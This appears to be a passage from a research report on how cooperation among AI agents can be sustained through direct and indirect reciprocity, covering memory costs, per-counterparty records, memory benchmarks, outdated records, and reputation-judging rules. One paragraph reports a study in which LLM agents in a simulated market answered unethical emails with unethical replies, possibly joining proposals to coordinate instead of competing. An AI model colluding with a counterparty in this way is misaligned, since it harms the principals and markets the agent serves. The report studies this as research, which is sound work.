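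The punishment works by contagion. A defector turns its victim into a defector, both then turn others, and eventually the original defector starts meeting agents that no longer cooperate. Suppose 1,000 agents pair up at random in every round and one begins to defect. The number of defectors almost doubles each round at first, reaching about 120 after seven rounds and 640 after ten. After twelve rounds, almost no agents cooperate.

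Contagious punishment works much faster than waiting to meet the same victim again. With b = 3 and c = 1, the threat of contagion makes defection unprofitable if agents expect to play about nine rounds. With Tit-for-Tat and random pairing, the same 1,000 agents would need about 500 interactions each. Contagious punishment therefore avoids the limits from rare meetings and partner capacity without any exchange of information.

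The first weakness of this threat is that agents may not want to carry it out. If an agent meets the only defector in a population of 1,000, almost everyone else is still cooperating, and by starting to defect the agent would hasten the collapse of cooperation it benefits from. *Lecture 16* (Pei, 2023) explains that the agent may prefer to keep cooperating in order to slow the contagion. Kandori's proof avoids this problem by assuming that an agent loses so much when it cooperates with a defector that continuing to cooperate is too risky. The loss required becomes implausibly large as the population grows. In the donation game, this loss can't be adjusted separately, because it equals c, the same amount an agent saves by defecting against a cooperator.

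The second weakness is that an accident has the same effect as deliberate cheating. A single corrupted file would permanently end cooperation among all 1,000 agents.

Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, remedies both problems by making the punishment temporary. After each round, all agents see the same random signal, which with some probability triggers an amnesty that returns them all to cooperation. More frequent amnesties make the punishment milder. Ellison sets their frequency so that, when everyone is cooperating, an agent is indifferent between continuing to cooperate and defecting. Once a contagion has begun, an additional defector makes less difference, because other defectors would turn many of the same agents anyway. Cooperating to slow the contagion then achieves less, so agents prefer to carry out the punishment.

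Sufficiently patient agents can do without the signal by treating rounds 1, 11, 21 and so on as one game, rounds 2, 12, 22 and so on as another, and confining each punishment to the game in which the defection occurred. Both versions tolerate rare, independent accidents to some degree. Cooperation keeps recovering with the signal but eventually breaks down without it, though payoffs without it stay close to those of full cooperation if accidents are rare enough and agents patient enough. Camera (2024) proposes another compromise, which combines direct sanctions with a community punishment that comes and goes in cycles. This deters defection less than permanent punishment does, but gives agents more reason to punish when a defection occurs.

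None of these schemes suits every kind of dealing. In the donation game, an agent that switches to defection at least saves c each time. Pei contrasts this with a market in which sellers choose how much effort to make and buyers choose whether to trust them. A buyer who has met one lazy seller gains nothing by refusing to trust the next, who is probably honest, so simple contagion never starts. People may also not be inclined to punish this way. The students with two partners rarely defected against one after being cheated by the other, as contagious punishment would require.

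The most serious threat comes from agents that always defect. An amnesty is useful after an accident because everyone goes back to cooperating. If some agents never cooperate, the contagion restarts at once, and an agent that has been cheated several times may conclude that there are too many of them for cooperation to be worthwhile. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, prove that no strategy, contagion included, can sustain cooperation in a large population if agents are anonymous, meet at random and are sufficiently unsure how many of them always defect.

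Recognising partners does not help much. In the working-paper version, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (2020), cooperation remains impossible even when agents know who their partners are, if the square root of the population is large compared with the number of rounds that agents look ahead. Communities can make cooperation possible by splitting into smaller groups that deal only among themselves, but they give up some of the gains from trading with everyone else.

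## What AI agents can store and recall about their counterparties

A single persistent defector can undermine cooperation when an agent keeps one record for everybody, so an agent with many counterparties has good reason to keep a separate record of each. Premise 3 is that an agent can keep, or afford to keep, only a limited number of records. For a software agent, this limit depends on where it stores them.

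### Two places to keep a record

A language model's context window is all the text it can refer to while writing a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to working memory. The company's newest models have windows of 1 million tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Requests that exceed the window fail, and accuracy and recall decline as the window fills.

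An agent's context window does not carry over from one session to the next. Anthropic says, for example, that each session of Claude Code, its programming agent, begins with a fresh window. An agent with no other memory would treat every counterparty from earlier sessions as a newcomer, so its partners would have no reason to cooperate across sessions.

Developers can store an agent's notes outside the model, in files or a database. Claude Code loads its saved notes at the start of every session, so notes on thousands of counterparties would fill the context window whether or not the agent needed them. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a model can instead open a particular file when it needs it. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, offers a similar service called AgentCore Memory. According to AWS's *How it works*, every stored event carries an identifier for the "actor" the agent dealt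 with, which can be a person, another agent or some other system, so developers can already keep a separate record for each counterparty.

### A million counterparties

Suppose an agent keeps 1 kilobyte of text, or roughly 200 tokens, on each of a million counterparties. The records take up about 1 gigabyte, which would fit on a phone. But they contain about 200 million tokens, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's maximum input as 922,000 tokens. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens, and twice that for prompts of more than 272,000 tokens. Reading all the records once at the lower rate would take more than 700 prompts and cost about $2,000.

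Looking up one record by the counterparty's identifier avoids this. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Pricing* lists retrievals at $0.50 per 1,000, or $0.0005 each. Having GPT-6 Astra read the 200 tokens adds $0.002, for a total of $0.0025.

| Partners | Storage | Tokens in all records | Reading every record once | Looking up one record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 megabyte | 200,000 | $2 | $0.0025 |
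| 4,000 | 4 megabytes | 800,000 | $16 | $0.0025 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 gigabyte | 200 million | $2,000 or more | $0.0025 |

OpenAI charges a tenth as much for text it has cached from an earlier prompt. Reusing the same 1,000 records might therefore cut an agent's cost per deal from $2 to $0.20, which is still 80 times the price of a lookup.

### From a charge per place to a charge per lookup

In the simulation by Hižak and colleagues, an agent lost k units of payoff for each place in its memory at every encounter, which they justified by the energy a brain consumes. An AI agent that reads all its records before each deal similarly pays $0.002 per record each time. If one unit of payoff is worth $1, k is 0.002, not far from the 0.005 in their main runs. With the illustrative payoffs used earlier and no forgetting, the limit of 2/k would be 1,000 agents.

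An agent with a database pays a fixed amount ℓ for each lookup, however many records it holds. So ℓ replaces km in the earlier condition on f, the share of defectors that a Tit-for-Tat agent must have on record to keep up with them:

f ≥ 0.6 + 0.4ℓ.

If agents never lose a record, f eventually approaches 1, so Tit-for-Tat can persist in a group of any size as long as ℓ is less than 1. If a lookup costs a quarter of a cent, one unit of payoff must be worth more than that. The price of a lookup therefore sets a minimum value for deals but doesn't limit the number of partners. An agent that buys data for a fraction of a cent at a time might not find it worthwhile to check the seller.

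The agent can also check in only some meetings. If it cooperates whenever it skips a lookup, skipping has the same effect as forgetting, so the limit on forgiveness applies. The agent must check in at least c/(δb) of meetings, or about one in three when b is three times c and δ is close to 1. Partners must not be able to predict which meetings it will check.

Each place in memory still costs a little. AWS charges $0.25 to $0.75 a month per 1,000 long-term records, so a million records would cost at least $250 a month. If the agent makes 10,000 deals a month, that is 2.5 cents per deal for all the records, or k = 0.000000025 per record when a unit is worth $1. The limit of 2/k would then be 80 million agents. Well before a population reached that size, its members would meet too rarely for direct reciprocity. The payoffs are illustrative and prices change, but either would have to change enormously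 to bring the limit back to around 160.

### Finding the right record

A lookup by identifier is exact if the counterparty keeps the same identifier and the developer sets up the search correctly. AWS, for example, advises developers to end each storage path with a slash, because a search under "/actors/Alice" could otherwise also return records filed under "/actors/Alice2". An agent that acted on Alice2's records when dealing with Alice would be showing crosstalk.

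Agents can also search by meaning, for example to find out whether a supplier has ever delivered late. Such a search may return a similar record about a different supplier. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory announces metadata for long-term memory* (2026) describes a feature that reduces this risk by letting developers filter results on up to ten indexed fields.

The record must also contain the right information. Under AWS's standard instructions, a model is to extract facts only from the user's messages. If a counterparty is in the user role, its file could fill up with its own claims about itself, such as that it always delivers on time. The standard process also ignores messages from tools, including those from any program that checks the quality of a delivery. Developers can avoid both problems by writing their own instructions or by saving the outcome of each deal directly.

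Tests on group conversations offer the closest measurements of how well AI systems keep track of many parties. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Long-Horizon Memory for Multi-Party Collaborative Dialogues*, used a language model to generate a year of workplace chat for five projects. Each project had about 38 participants, 10,000 messages and 845,000 tokens. The researchers asked 2,400 questions under three conditions: the model read the whole history, received only the relevant passages, or relied on one of four memory systems to find them. The table gives some of Gemini 3 Flash's results as percentages of correct answers.

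| Type of question | Whole history | Relevant passages supplied | Best memory system |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single fact | 97.7 | 98.1 | 69.0 |
| Several facts combined | 26.5 | 88.4 | 10.8 |
| How long something took | 45.0 | 54.3 | 20.7 |
| A rule that had changed | 100.0 | 99.2 | 90.7 |

An agent playing Tit-for-Tat needs to remember only its partner's last move. If it failed to recall that move 31% of the time, like the best memory system in the first row, and treated those partners as newcomers, it would forgive 31% of defections. With b = 3c, that is safe if δ is at least about 0.48. Confidently recalling the wrong move would do more damage than forgetting it.

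Agents find it much harder to combine facts, for example to work out whether the seller that missed a deadline is the one a colleague recommended. Average accuracy across all the systems fell from 54.5% for questions about one chat group to 33.6% for two groups and 19.7% for three. Gemini 3 Flash usually answered correctly once it had the relevant passages, so its main difficulty was finding and connecting them.

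*GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested how well memory systems track who said what. Some questions used "I" or "my", so the system had to work out whose history mattered, and no system got more than 46.9% of these right. No system exceeded 27.1% on questions about decisions that had later changed. The best of five memory systems averaged 46.0% across all questions, barely ahead of an ordinary keyword search at 43.2%. One reason is that many memory systems use a speaker's identity only to separate one user's store from another's. They also overwrite conflicting statements, even when these come from different people.

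Systems would make fewer errors in ordinary use than these scores suggest, because the researchers kept only questions that a competent search system had already failed. The scores also don't measure how often a system credited the wrong person. Yang and colleagues sorted errors by whether the system failed to find the evidence (41% to 79% of questions) or found it and answered wrongly (7% to 24%).

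A newer system labels each record with the person who supplied the information and the person it concerns. If Alice says Bob has agreed to something, the record goes under Bob's name with Alice as the source. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2026) report in *SpeakerMem-R1* that the system scored 47.9% on the *GroupMemBench* questions and about 62% on those of Hu and colleagues. The improvement was inconsistent. With GPT-5.6-luna as the underlying model, the system scored 42.7% on *GroupMemBench*, below keyword search at 46.2%.

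Zheng and colleagues also showed how much accuracy depends on good records. When they gave extra training to the small model that writes the records and left the search and answering stages unchanged, accuracy on 305 questions rose from 57.4% to 68.2%. But the system assumes a reliable list of participants and still has trouble with people who use several names.

An agent that knows its counterparties' identifiers could avoid much of this difficulty by storing the outcome of its last deal with each one in a separate field and using prose only for details. This is an inference from how databases work, since these benchmarks tested recall of conversations rather than database lookups.

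### Outdated records

An agent may retrieve memories about the right counterparty and still act on an outdated one. *GroupMemBench* found this with decisions, and *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) examined it in cases where older and newer memories conflict. One memory system, LightMem, retrieved only the old memory in 70.57% of cases, and the agent then answered correctly 12.15% of the time. If an agent missed its partners' latest moves that often, a defection would affect its next move less than 30% of the time, too rarely to deter defection when b = 3c.

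Retrieving both entries may not help. *When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a model on 100 questions, 74 of which had an older answer that conflicted with the current one. Given the full text, the model correctly answered all 26 of the other questions but only 11 of these 74. It got 19 of the 74 right when a keyword search supplied only 64 tokens. Comparing the two sets of questions exaggerates the effect of conflict, though, because the model could answer 19 of the 26 without any records, but none of the 74.

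A program that always reads the entry with the latest date would avoid this confusion. The confusion can arise because, under AWS's standard instructions, the model adds a contradictory fact as a new record and keeps the old one.

Dates are less useful when nobody states that an old fact has changed. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 such scenarios. In one, a user who lives in Seattle later mentions setting up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. The study tested whether models noticed the change, rejected a question that assumed the old fact, and acted on the new fact without prompting. The best model succeeded 55.2% of the time. The models tested included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are older than GPT-6 Astra, so current models may do better. The scenarios concerned facts about users; the equivalent for a counterparty might be a supplier mentioning in passing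 that it now uses a cheaper model.

### Limits on keeping data

Records of past deals may contain personal data about the people a counterparty represents, and an operator may have to delete that data on request or after a fixed period. AWS's memory service deletes raw events after a period the developer chooses (30 days in one of its pricing examples). Anthropic's *Memory tool* can be used under an arrangement in which Anthropic keeps no data after returning a response, but the memory files remain in the customer's own application.

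Deleting a record has the same effect as forgetting it. Suppose an agent deletes each record after 30 days and meets a partner at random intervals that average g days. The record still exists at the next meeting with probability 1 − e^(−30/g). If b = 3c and δ is close to 1, cooperation requires this probability to be at least one third, which holds for g up to about 74 days. A 30-day rule would undermine cooperation mainly with partners whose average gap is longer than that.

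Tit-for-Tat requires only the partner's identifier and last move, so an operator could delete the other details of a deal early. If the identifier points to a particular person, even this record may count as personal data.

### When the counterparty changes

Even an accurate, current record can be a poor guide if the counterparty's model or instructions change between deals, because the agent could keep its identifier and its good record through either change. According to AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model launched on September 8, 2026, and AWS may withdraw it as early as September 8, 2027. Agents that run on it through AWS would then need another model. An operator can change an agent's instructions far more often. In Claude Code, for example, they can be an ordinary text file that the program loads at the start of each session.

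No one appears to have measured how much an agent's behavior changes when its operator switches models. The change could be large, since the models in *The Memory Curse* cooperated at very different rates in the same game.

The harm an outdated record does depends on how the agent uses it. Suppose a partner has cooperated 50 times and then, after an update, always defects. A Tit-for-Tat agent loses c once and stops cooperating. An agent that cooperates with any partner that has cooperated in at least 90% of all its recorded deals would lose c six times before stopping. If the partner had cooperated 500 times before the update, that agent would lose c 56 times. Giving more weight to recent deals would reduce these losses.

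An agent playing Tit-for-Tat also does not need to predict what its partner will do. The strategy deters defection by making it unprofitable, and whoever collects the partner's earnings has the same reason to avoid punishment before and after the partner is updated. This reason weakens only if the earnings may soon go to somebody else. Let ρ be the probability that the earnings change owner between two meetings, and suppose that the present owner does not care what the next owner earns. Cooperation then requires δ(1 − ρ)b ≥ c. With δ = 0.9 and b = 3c, it can survive as long as ρ is no more than about 63%.

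All of this assumes that agents respond to a defection by withholding cooperation, but language-model agents may respond differently. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examined emails between agents in a simulated market. The odds of an unethical reply were 1.65 times as high (95% interval 1.25 to 2.18) if at least one of the counterparty's last five emails had been unethical. Going along with a proposal to coordinate instead of competing could count as an unethical reply, but refusing one did not. Some of these agents may therefore have joined in a counterparty's misconduct, which would reward it instead of deterring it.

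## What information from third parties adds

A database lets an agent keep an accurate record of everyone it has dealt with, but that record gives a partner no reason to behave well if the two will never meet again. News of how partners treat others can give them one. We can work out when such news helps, and by how much, with the unified model of Schmid and colleagues, which covers both direct and indirect reciprocity and is the source of the exact formula for δ used earlier.

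### One model for both kinds of reciprocity

In the model, pairs drawn at random from n agents play the donation game. Each agent rates every other agent good or bad, cooperates with those it rates good, and defects against the rest. Agents start by rating everyone good. An agent rates a partner good after the partner cooperates, and with probability q after the partner defects.

All the other agents watch each interaction, and each misreads an action with probability ε, the observation error. When an agent sees Y deal with someone else, it updates its rating of Y with probability λ.

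Suppose Y sends junk to X and then a careful summary to Z. If λ = 0, X considers only how Y has treated it, so it defects when it next meets Y. This rule is Generous Tit-for-Tat. If λ = 1, X considers Y's latest action toward anyone, so it cooperates. Schmid and colleagues call this rule Generous Scoring.

In a large population, an agent depends mostly on information from third parties even when λ is low, because it sees far more dealings than it takes part in. With 2,001 agents and λ = 0.01, an agent will have updated its rating of a partner between one meeting with that partner and the next about 95% of the time.

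### When each kind can sustain cooperation

Suppose everyone plays Generous Scoring and one agent considers defecting. It saves c now and pays for it at its next interaction, whoever the partner is. Let w be the probability that the agent interacts with anyone again. If it cooperates now, its next partner reads this correctly with probability 1 − ε. If it defects, the partner mistakes this for cooperation with probability ε. Cooperating therefore raises its chance of receiving b by (1 − 2ε)(1 − q), and it pays when

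w(1 − 2ε)(1 − q)b ≥ c.

The condition for direct reciprocity was δ(1 − q)b ≥ c. Reputation replaces δ, the probability of meeting the same partner again, with the probability of meeting anyone again, which can be close to 1 in a market where δ is close to 0. But observation errors weaken the incentive to cooperate.

The exact thresholds also allow for the small chance that the next partner is the same one, which remembers the last interaction correctly. Direct reciprocity can sustain cooperation if

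δ ≥ c/b,

and indirect reciprocity can do so if

δ ≥ c/[b + (n − 2)((1 − 2ε)b − c)].

In a market of 2,001 agents that average 100 interactions each, with b = 3, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, the re-meeting probability δ is about 100/2,100, or 0.048. This is far below the 0.333 that direct reciprocity requires, so direct reciprocity fails. Indirect reciprocity requires only 1/(3 + 1,999 × 1.4), or about 0.0004, and δ is more than 100 times that.

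For a large population, the second threshold requires an average of at least c/((1 − 2ε)b − c) interactions per agent, or 0.71 in this example, regardless of the number of partners. Direct reciprocity with 2,000 partners would require an average of 1,000 interactions per agent, and more as the market grew.

The next table shows the same market at different error rates. The last column gives the most forgiveness agents can show when they average 100 interactions each.

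| Observation error (ε) | Smallest δ for indirect reciprocity | Interactions needed per agent | Most forgiveness possible (q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00025 | 0.5 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 0.00036 | 0.71 | 58% |
| 0.2 | 0.00062 | 1.25 | 44% |
| 0.3 | 0.0025 | 5 | 16% |
| 1/3 | 0.33 | 1,000 | none |

The two thresholds are equal when ε = (1 − c/b)/2, which is 1/3 here. Above that rate, direct reciprocity has the lower threshold. The change is abrupt in a large population. At ε = 0.334, reputation cannot sustain cooperation among 2,001 agents however often they interact, while direct reciprocity can still sustain it if δ is at least 1/3.

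The main example's error limit of one third is lenient, since an observer that guessed would be wrong half the time. The limit is lower when cooperation produces a smaller gain. If b is only 1.2 times c, the advantage reverses at an error rate of about 8%. If observers sometimes miss defections but never misread cooperation, as might happen when cheats hide what they do, the factor 1 − 2ε becomes 1 − ε, and the limit in the main example rises to two thirds.

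This reversal also depends on the assumption that agents never misjudge their own dealings, which favours direct reciprocity. An agent that buys code it cannot test properly may misjudge the seller as easily as an onlooker would. Schmid and colleagues show that if first-hand and third-party observations have the same error rate, reputation can sustain cooperation wherever direct reciprocity can.

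If agents can sustain cooperation by mixing the two kinds of information (λ between 0 and 1), they can also sustain it using only one kind (λ = 0 or λ = 1). When errors are rare, more complicated strategies don't extend the range of conditions under which agents can sustain cooperation either.

### How much agents must see

The thresholds assume that everyone observes every interaction, which is a strong assumption. The 2,001 agents in the example have about 100,000 interactions in total, and each agent would have to observe all of them even though it takes part in only 100.

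The model also gives an idea of how far agents could fall short of this. Missing an interaction has the same effect as seeing it and not using it, so λ can stand for the share of others' dealings that an agent sees. The threshold then becomes

δ ≥ c/[b + (n − 2)λ((1 − 2ε)b − c)].

In the example, λ needs to be only about 0.0064. Each agent would have to see about 640 of the 100,000 interactions and could not forgive any defections. If each agent saw 1% of interactions, it could forgive about 20% of defections. These figures assume that agents see a random sample. If a seller could choose which of its deals others saw, even a much larger sample could be worthless.

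Seeing a small share of others' interactions is less useful in a small population. When Schmid and colleagues let players see 1% of others' interactions in a population of 50, the conditions that had favoured indirect reciprocity disappeared. A player in that population has an average of 48 other interactions between two meetings with the same partner, and the partner sees about 0.5 of them on average. Among 2,001 agents, the partner would see about 20.

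### Which kind evolves

Always-defect is stable under both direct and indirect reciprocity, so reputation can protect cooperation only once enough agents reciprocate. Schmid and colleagues derive the payoffs for a very large population in which a share z reciprocates, forgiving defections with probability q, and the rest always defect.

Reputation limits a defector's earnings sooner. Under direct reciprocity, as derived earlier, a defector receives b from a reciprocator in a share 1 − δ + δq of their meetings. Under indirect reciprocity, reciprocators know the defector's reputation even at a first meeting, so it receives b only when they forgive it, which happens in a share q of meetings. At δ = 1/2 and q = 1/3, this halves the defector's average income per meeting, from two thirds of b to one third.

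But reputation also harms reciprocators when there are many defectors. Observers in this model judge what an agent did without considering to whom, so a reciprocator that refuses to help a defector counts as having defected. With q = 1/3 and defectors making up half of the population, reciprocators rate one another good only two thirds of the time. When 90% of agents reciprocate, they rate one another good 89% of the time. This problem doesn't arise under direct reciprocity, because the refusal affects only the defector's rating of the reciprocator.

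Setting the two types' payoffs equal gives the share of reciprocators above which cooperation earns the higher payoff. With reputation, this threshold is c/((1 − q)b) however often pairs meet, while with direct reciprocity it falls as δ rises. The table uses b = 3, c = 1 and q = 1/3.

| Re-meeting probability (δ) | Share needed with direct reciprocity | Share needed with reputation |
|---|---|---|
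| 0.5 | 100% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 33% | 50% |
| close to 1 | 25% | 50% |

Being less forgiving lowers both figures, but the share needed with reputation never falls below c/b, which is one third here. In long relationships, a few strict Tit-for-Tat players can do better than the defectors around them.

The simulations gave the same result with 50 players and b five times c. Reputation produced more cooperation when players met only a few times, but direct reciprocity produced more when they met endlessly, even though observers made no errors. Frequent mutation, in which players try strategies at random, barely reduced cooperation under direct reciprocity. With reputation, cooperation fell quickly once the population was trying more than about one new strategy per generation, because new strategies kept arriving and stopped reciprocators from becoming a large majority.

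When players could choose which kind of information to use, their choices mostly matched the thresholds. With δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, defectors prevailed. With δ = 0.9 and almost no errors, players cooperated about 77% of the time and relied mainly on reputation. With δ = 0.999 and a 1% error rate, they relied mainly on their own experience.

Schmid's (2021) doctoral thesis, *Evolution of cooperation via (in)direct reciprocity under imperfect information*, reviews older models with similar results. In one, Nakamaru and Kawata let up to 39 strategies compete, some of which spread or believed rumours. Defectors won if pairs met at most once on average, strategies that used rumours could succeed if pairs met slightly more often, and players resembling Tit-for-Tat persisted when pairs met many times.

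### Dealings that are not donation games

All of these results are for the donation game, in which one agent's cooperation is worth the same whatever the other does. In many real dealings, its value depends on what the other does. For example, if two agents each write half of a computer program, either half may be worthless unless both work.

Hübner, Schmid and colleagues (2025), in *Stable strategies of direct and indirect reciprocity across all social dilemmas*, extend the model to every two-player game in which individual and joint interests conflict. They prove that cooperation can be stable in all of them, using either kind of reciprocity or any mixture, if agents interact often enough and errors are rare enough. But Generous Scoring no longer suffices, because if there is any observation error, a stable strategy that responds to third-party information must depend on more than the partner's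 last action, except in the donation game and others with the same additive payoffs.

The remedy is to look at both sides of the partner's last interaction. If Y sent junk to Z, an observer also needs to know whether Z had sent junk to Y. Reputation records for such dealings therefore have to include the actions of each agent's counterparties as well as its own.

Reputation's advantage over direct reciprocity remains large when there are no errors. If cooperating with a defector loses 2 units instead of 1 and the other payoffs stay the same, direct reciprocity requires δ to be at least 0.5 for the strategies that Hübner and colleagues construct, while reputation among 2,001 agents requires δ to be at least about 0.0005.

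These strategies work by giving a deviating agent the same payoff whatever it does. Cooperation is therefore stable only in the sense that no single agent can do better by changing its strategy. Defecting doesn't lower an agent's payoff, so defection could spread by chance.

### Passing on the last treatment received

An agent could try to do without private histories or reputations by treating its next partner as its last partner treated it. This is generalized reciprocity, and it is appealing because the agent has to remember only one action and does not have to recognise anybody. *The co-evolution of direct, indirect and generalized reciprocity* (Pal, Hilbe and Glynatsi, 2024) adds it to the unified model.

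An agent can treat its next partner the way its last partner treated it. Sustaining cooperation this way requires the same re-meeting probability as direct reciprocity, δ above c/b. When two such agents meet, they swap the actions they last received, so a single defection passes from agent to agent without multiplying. At any given meeting, the original defector is no more likely to receive that defection back than to meet its victim again. Under Kandori's contagious punishment, defections multiply, so the punishment works faster.

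Under generalized reciprocity, agents can also forgive almost no defections. With 2,001 agents, b = 3, c = 1 and δ close to 1, they can forgive at most 0.1% of defections, compared with 67% under direct reciprocity.

In simulations where players rarely tried new strategies, this option reduced cooperation. Players who cooperated through direct reciprocity earned the same as players who passed on kindness, so the second group could replace the first by chance. Defectors then took over. When players tried a random strategy in about one update in ten, direct reciprocity dominated and cooperation was high. At much higher or lower rates, cooperation fell to about 50%. Pal and colleagues did not reduce players' payoffs for using memory, and suspect that doing so would make defection even more likely.

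### When Tit-for-Tat forgets

If an agent's memory is the weak point, reputation might substitute for it. The best evidence for this is the simulation in *Social Closure and the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*. The main runs placed 240 agents on random networks, each connected to about 24 neighbours. In every period, each agent played the Prisoner's Dilemma with all its neighbours, and some agents then copied their most successful neighbour.

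Two of the competing strategies used third-party information. Connected Reciprocity copied a partner's last action toward a shared contact, while Unconnected Reciprocity copied the partner's action toward any of its contacts. With perfect recall, Tit-for-Tat usually won, even in larger populations. With imperfect recall, Connected Reciprocity replaced it, and the population ended up either cooperating about half the time or not at all. The study concludes that limited memory, not population size, causes direct reciprocity to decline.

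That conclusion is only partly justified. Agents met every connection in every period, however large the population, so growth could not make repeat meetings less likely, as it does when agents meet at random. The comparison was also uneven, because only Tit-for-Tat agents forgot, while agents using reputation always knew what their partners had done to others. The simulation shows that accurate third-party information can work better than a faulty memory, but an agent that forgets its own dealings might well also forget what it has heard about other agents' dealings.

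### Counting the records

In the unified model, agents that use reputation have more to remember than agents that rely on direct reciprocity. Each keeps its own rating of all n − 1 other agents, including those it has never met. An agent that relies on direct reciprocity needs records only of the agents it has dealt with.

The agents could instead share a single register, which would need only n records, one for each agent. The table compares the three arrangements for the 2,001 agents with 100 interactions each.

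| Arrangement | Records held by each agent | Records in all | Updates to records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reciprocity | about 98 | about 195,000 | 200,000 |
| Reputation, separate ratings | 2,000 | 4 million | 400 million |
| Reputation, shared register | none | 2,001 | 200,000 |

A rating of good or bad takes one bit, so 2,000 of them would fit in 250 bytes. Keeping separate ratings is demanding mainly because every agent has to track everyone else's dealings. With more detailed records, storage matters too. At the prices in the last section, a million records cost at least $250 a month to store. If a million agents each kept their own set, they would pay $250 million a month in total, while one shared register would still cost $250.

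With a register, agents therefore don't have to keep their own records of past interactions, but someone must still collect an account of each one, match it to the right agent and store it. Agents must also look up their partners and have reason to trust what they find. The gossiping Tit-for-Tat agents described earlier had more to remember, since each still kept its own list of cheats.

### Who pays for the information

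Reputation can also break down because nobody wants to take on the burden it imposes. Brush, Brännström and Dieckmann (2018) examine this in *Indirect reciprocity with negative assortment and limited information can promote cooperation*. Their model contains agents that always cooperate, agents that always defect, and discriminators, which help those they have seen helping others. Each discriminator observes only a share of the population in each round and may forget what it has seen.

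Limited information could be enough for discriminators to keep defectors out. In one setting, b was ten times c, agents were slightly more likely to deal with types other than their own, and discriminators observed 30% of the population per round. They could keep defectors out if they remembered 60% of what they knew from one round to the next, but at 25% only universal defection was stable.

With perfect memory, though, defectors returned and survived alongside unconditional cooperators and discriminators. Discriminators now recognised unconditional cooperators more reliably, which helped the cooperators displace some discriminators. That left more agents for defectors to exploit.

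Charging for information had a similar effect. In another setting, with c = 1 and b = 10, discriminators paid a single fee to gather and store information for ten rounds. Cooperation survived a fee of 0.005. At 0.035, defectors became a permanent part of the population, and at 0.065 they took it over. Such small fees matter because unconditional cooperators benefit from the discriminators' vigilance without paying the fee. Brush and colleagues used a setting in which cooperation was only just stable, so other populations might tolerate higher fees. A market for AI agents could face the same problem if each agent decided for itself whether to pay for reputation checks.

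An agent can consult third parties less often by asking only about strangers. Pollock and Dugatkin proposed a strategy that does this, Observer Tit-for-Tat, which uses a new partner's conduct towards others at the first meeting and its own experience from then on. The number of consultations saved depends on how an agent spreads its business. If an agent had 100 interactions with partners chosen at random from 2,000, about 98 would be first meetings and would require the register. The agent described earlier, which gave 80% of its business to ten regular partners, would need the register for only about 30.

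## How reputations are judged and why observers disagree

In the unified model, a reciprocator that refuses to help a defector damages its own reputation. This weakness comes from image scoring, a rule that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed in 1998. Under image scoring, cooperating improves an agent's reputation and defecting damages it, whoever the other agent is. Generous Scoring is a forgiving version of this rule.

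### Why image scoring fails

In the simplest version, an agent has a good reputation if it cooperated in its last interaction and a bad one otherwise. Suppose X meets Y, a known cheat, with b = 3 and c = 1. If X refuses to help, it saves 1, but its next partner sees a defection and withholds help worth 3. X does better by helping Y, so it has no reason to punish cheats. *The evolution of private reputations in information-abundant landscapes* (Michel-Mata, Kawakatsu and colleagues, 2024) calls this the scoring dilemma. Agents that help everyone keep better reputations than agents that discriminate, so they take over, and defectors then exploit them.

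Forgiveness reduces the dilemma but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example with 10% observation errors, when agents forgive 58% of defections, an agent does equally well whether it helps or refuses a cheat, so it still has no incentive to refuse. If agents forgive less than that, it does better to help the cheat.

Accidents are also a problem, because each refusal gives the refuser a bad reputation, which leads to another refusal. Suppose a share h of ratings is good, so agents cooperate in a share h of their interactions. If observers err at a rate μ, they give good ratings to a share h(1 − μ) + (1 − h)μ of actions. This equals h only when h is one half, so even a tiny error rate eventually halves cooperation, as memory errors did between Tit-for-Tat players.

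### Taking the other agent into account

Observers can avoid both problems by checking whom the agent refused to help. Refusing to help an agent with a bad reputation is a justified defection and need not damage the refusing agent's reputation. *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization* (Murase and Hilbe, 2024) compares image scoring with three rules of this kind. The last column of the table comes from the paper's equations, assuming that everyone follows the rule, all agents share one rating of each agent, and 2% of ratings are wrong.

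| Rule | Helps a good agent | Refuses a good agent | Helps a bad agent | Refuses a bad agent | Share of good ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad | 50% |
| Simple Standing | good | bad | good | good | 98% |
| Stern Judging | good | bad | bad | good | 98% |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad | 50% |

Under Stern Judging, suppose Y has sent junk to a good agent and now has a bad reputation. If X refuses Y, it keeps its good reputation, which is worth 3 units at its next meeting. If X helps Y, it loses that reputation and 1 unit as well. Refusing is therefore better by 4 units, whereas under image scoring it was worse by 2. Y can recover its good reputation by helping a good agent, though that agent will refuse Y this time.

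Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched systematically for rules that work. They allowed a rating to depend on what the agent did, the other agent's reputation and the agent's own previous reputation. Each of these has two possible values, so an observer must judge eight kinds of case. The possible ways of judging them, combined with the possible rules for when to cooperate, give 4,096 strategies.

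Eight strategies, now called the leading eight, sustained full cooperation and kept defectors out. They agree on five of the eight cases. Helping a good agent always earns a good reputation, even for an agent that had a bad one, and refusing a good agent always earns a bad one. A good agent that refuses a bad agent stays good. In the other three cases, the recipient is bad and the acting agent can be rated either good or bad, which gives eight possible rules. Simple Standing and Stern Judging are two of them. *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) identifies exactly which rules are stable when actions or ratings contain errors.

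These results assume that everyone shares the same ratings, as if a central authority assigned them. If agents judge for themselves, they may disagree about whether a refusal was justified.

### How one misreading spreads

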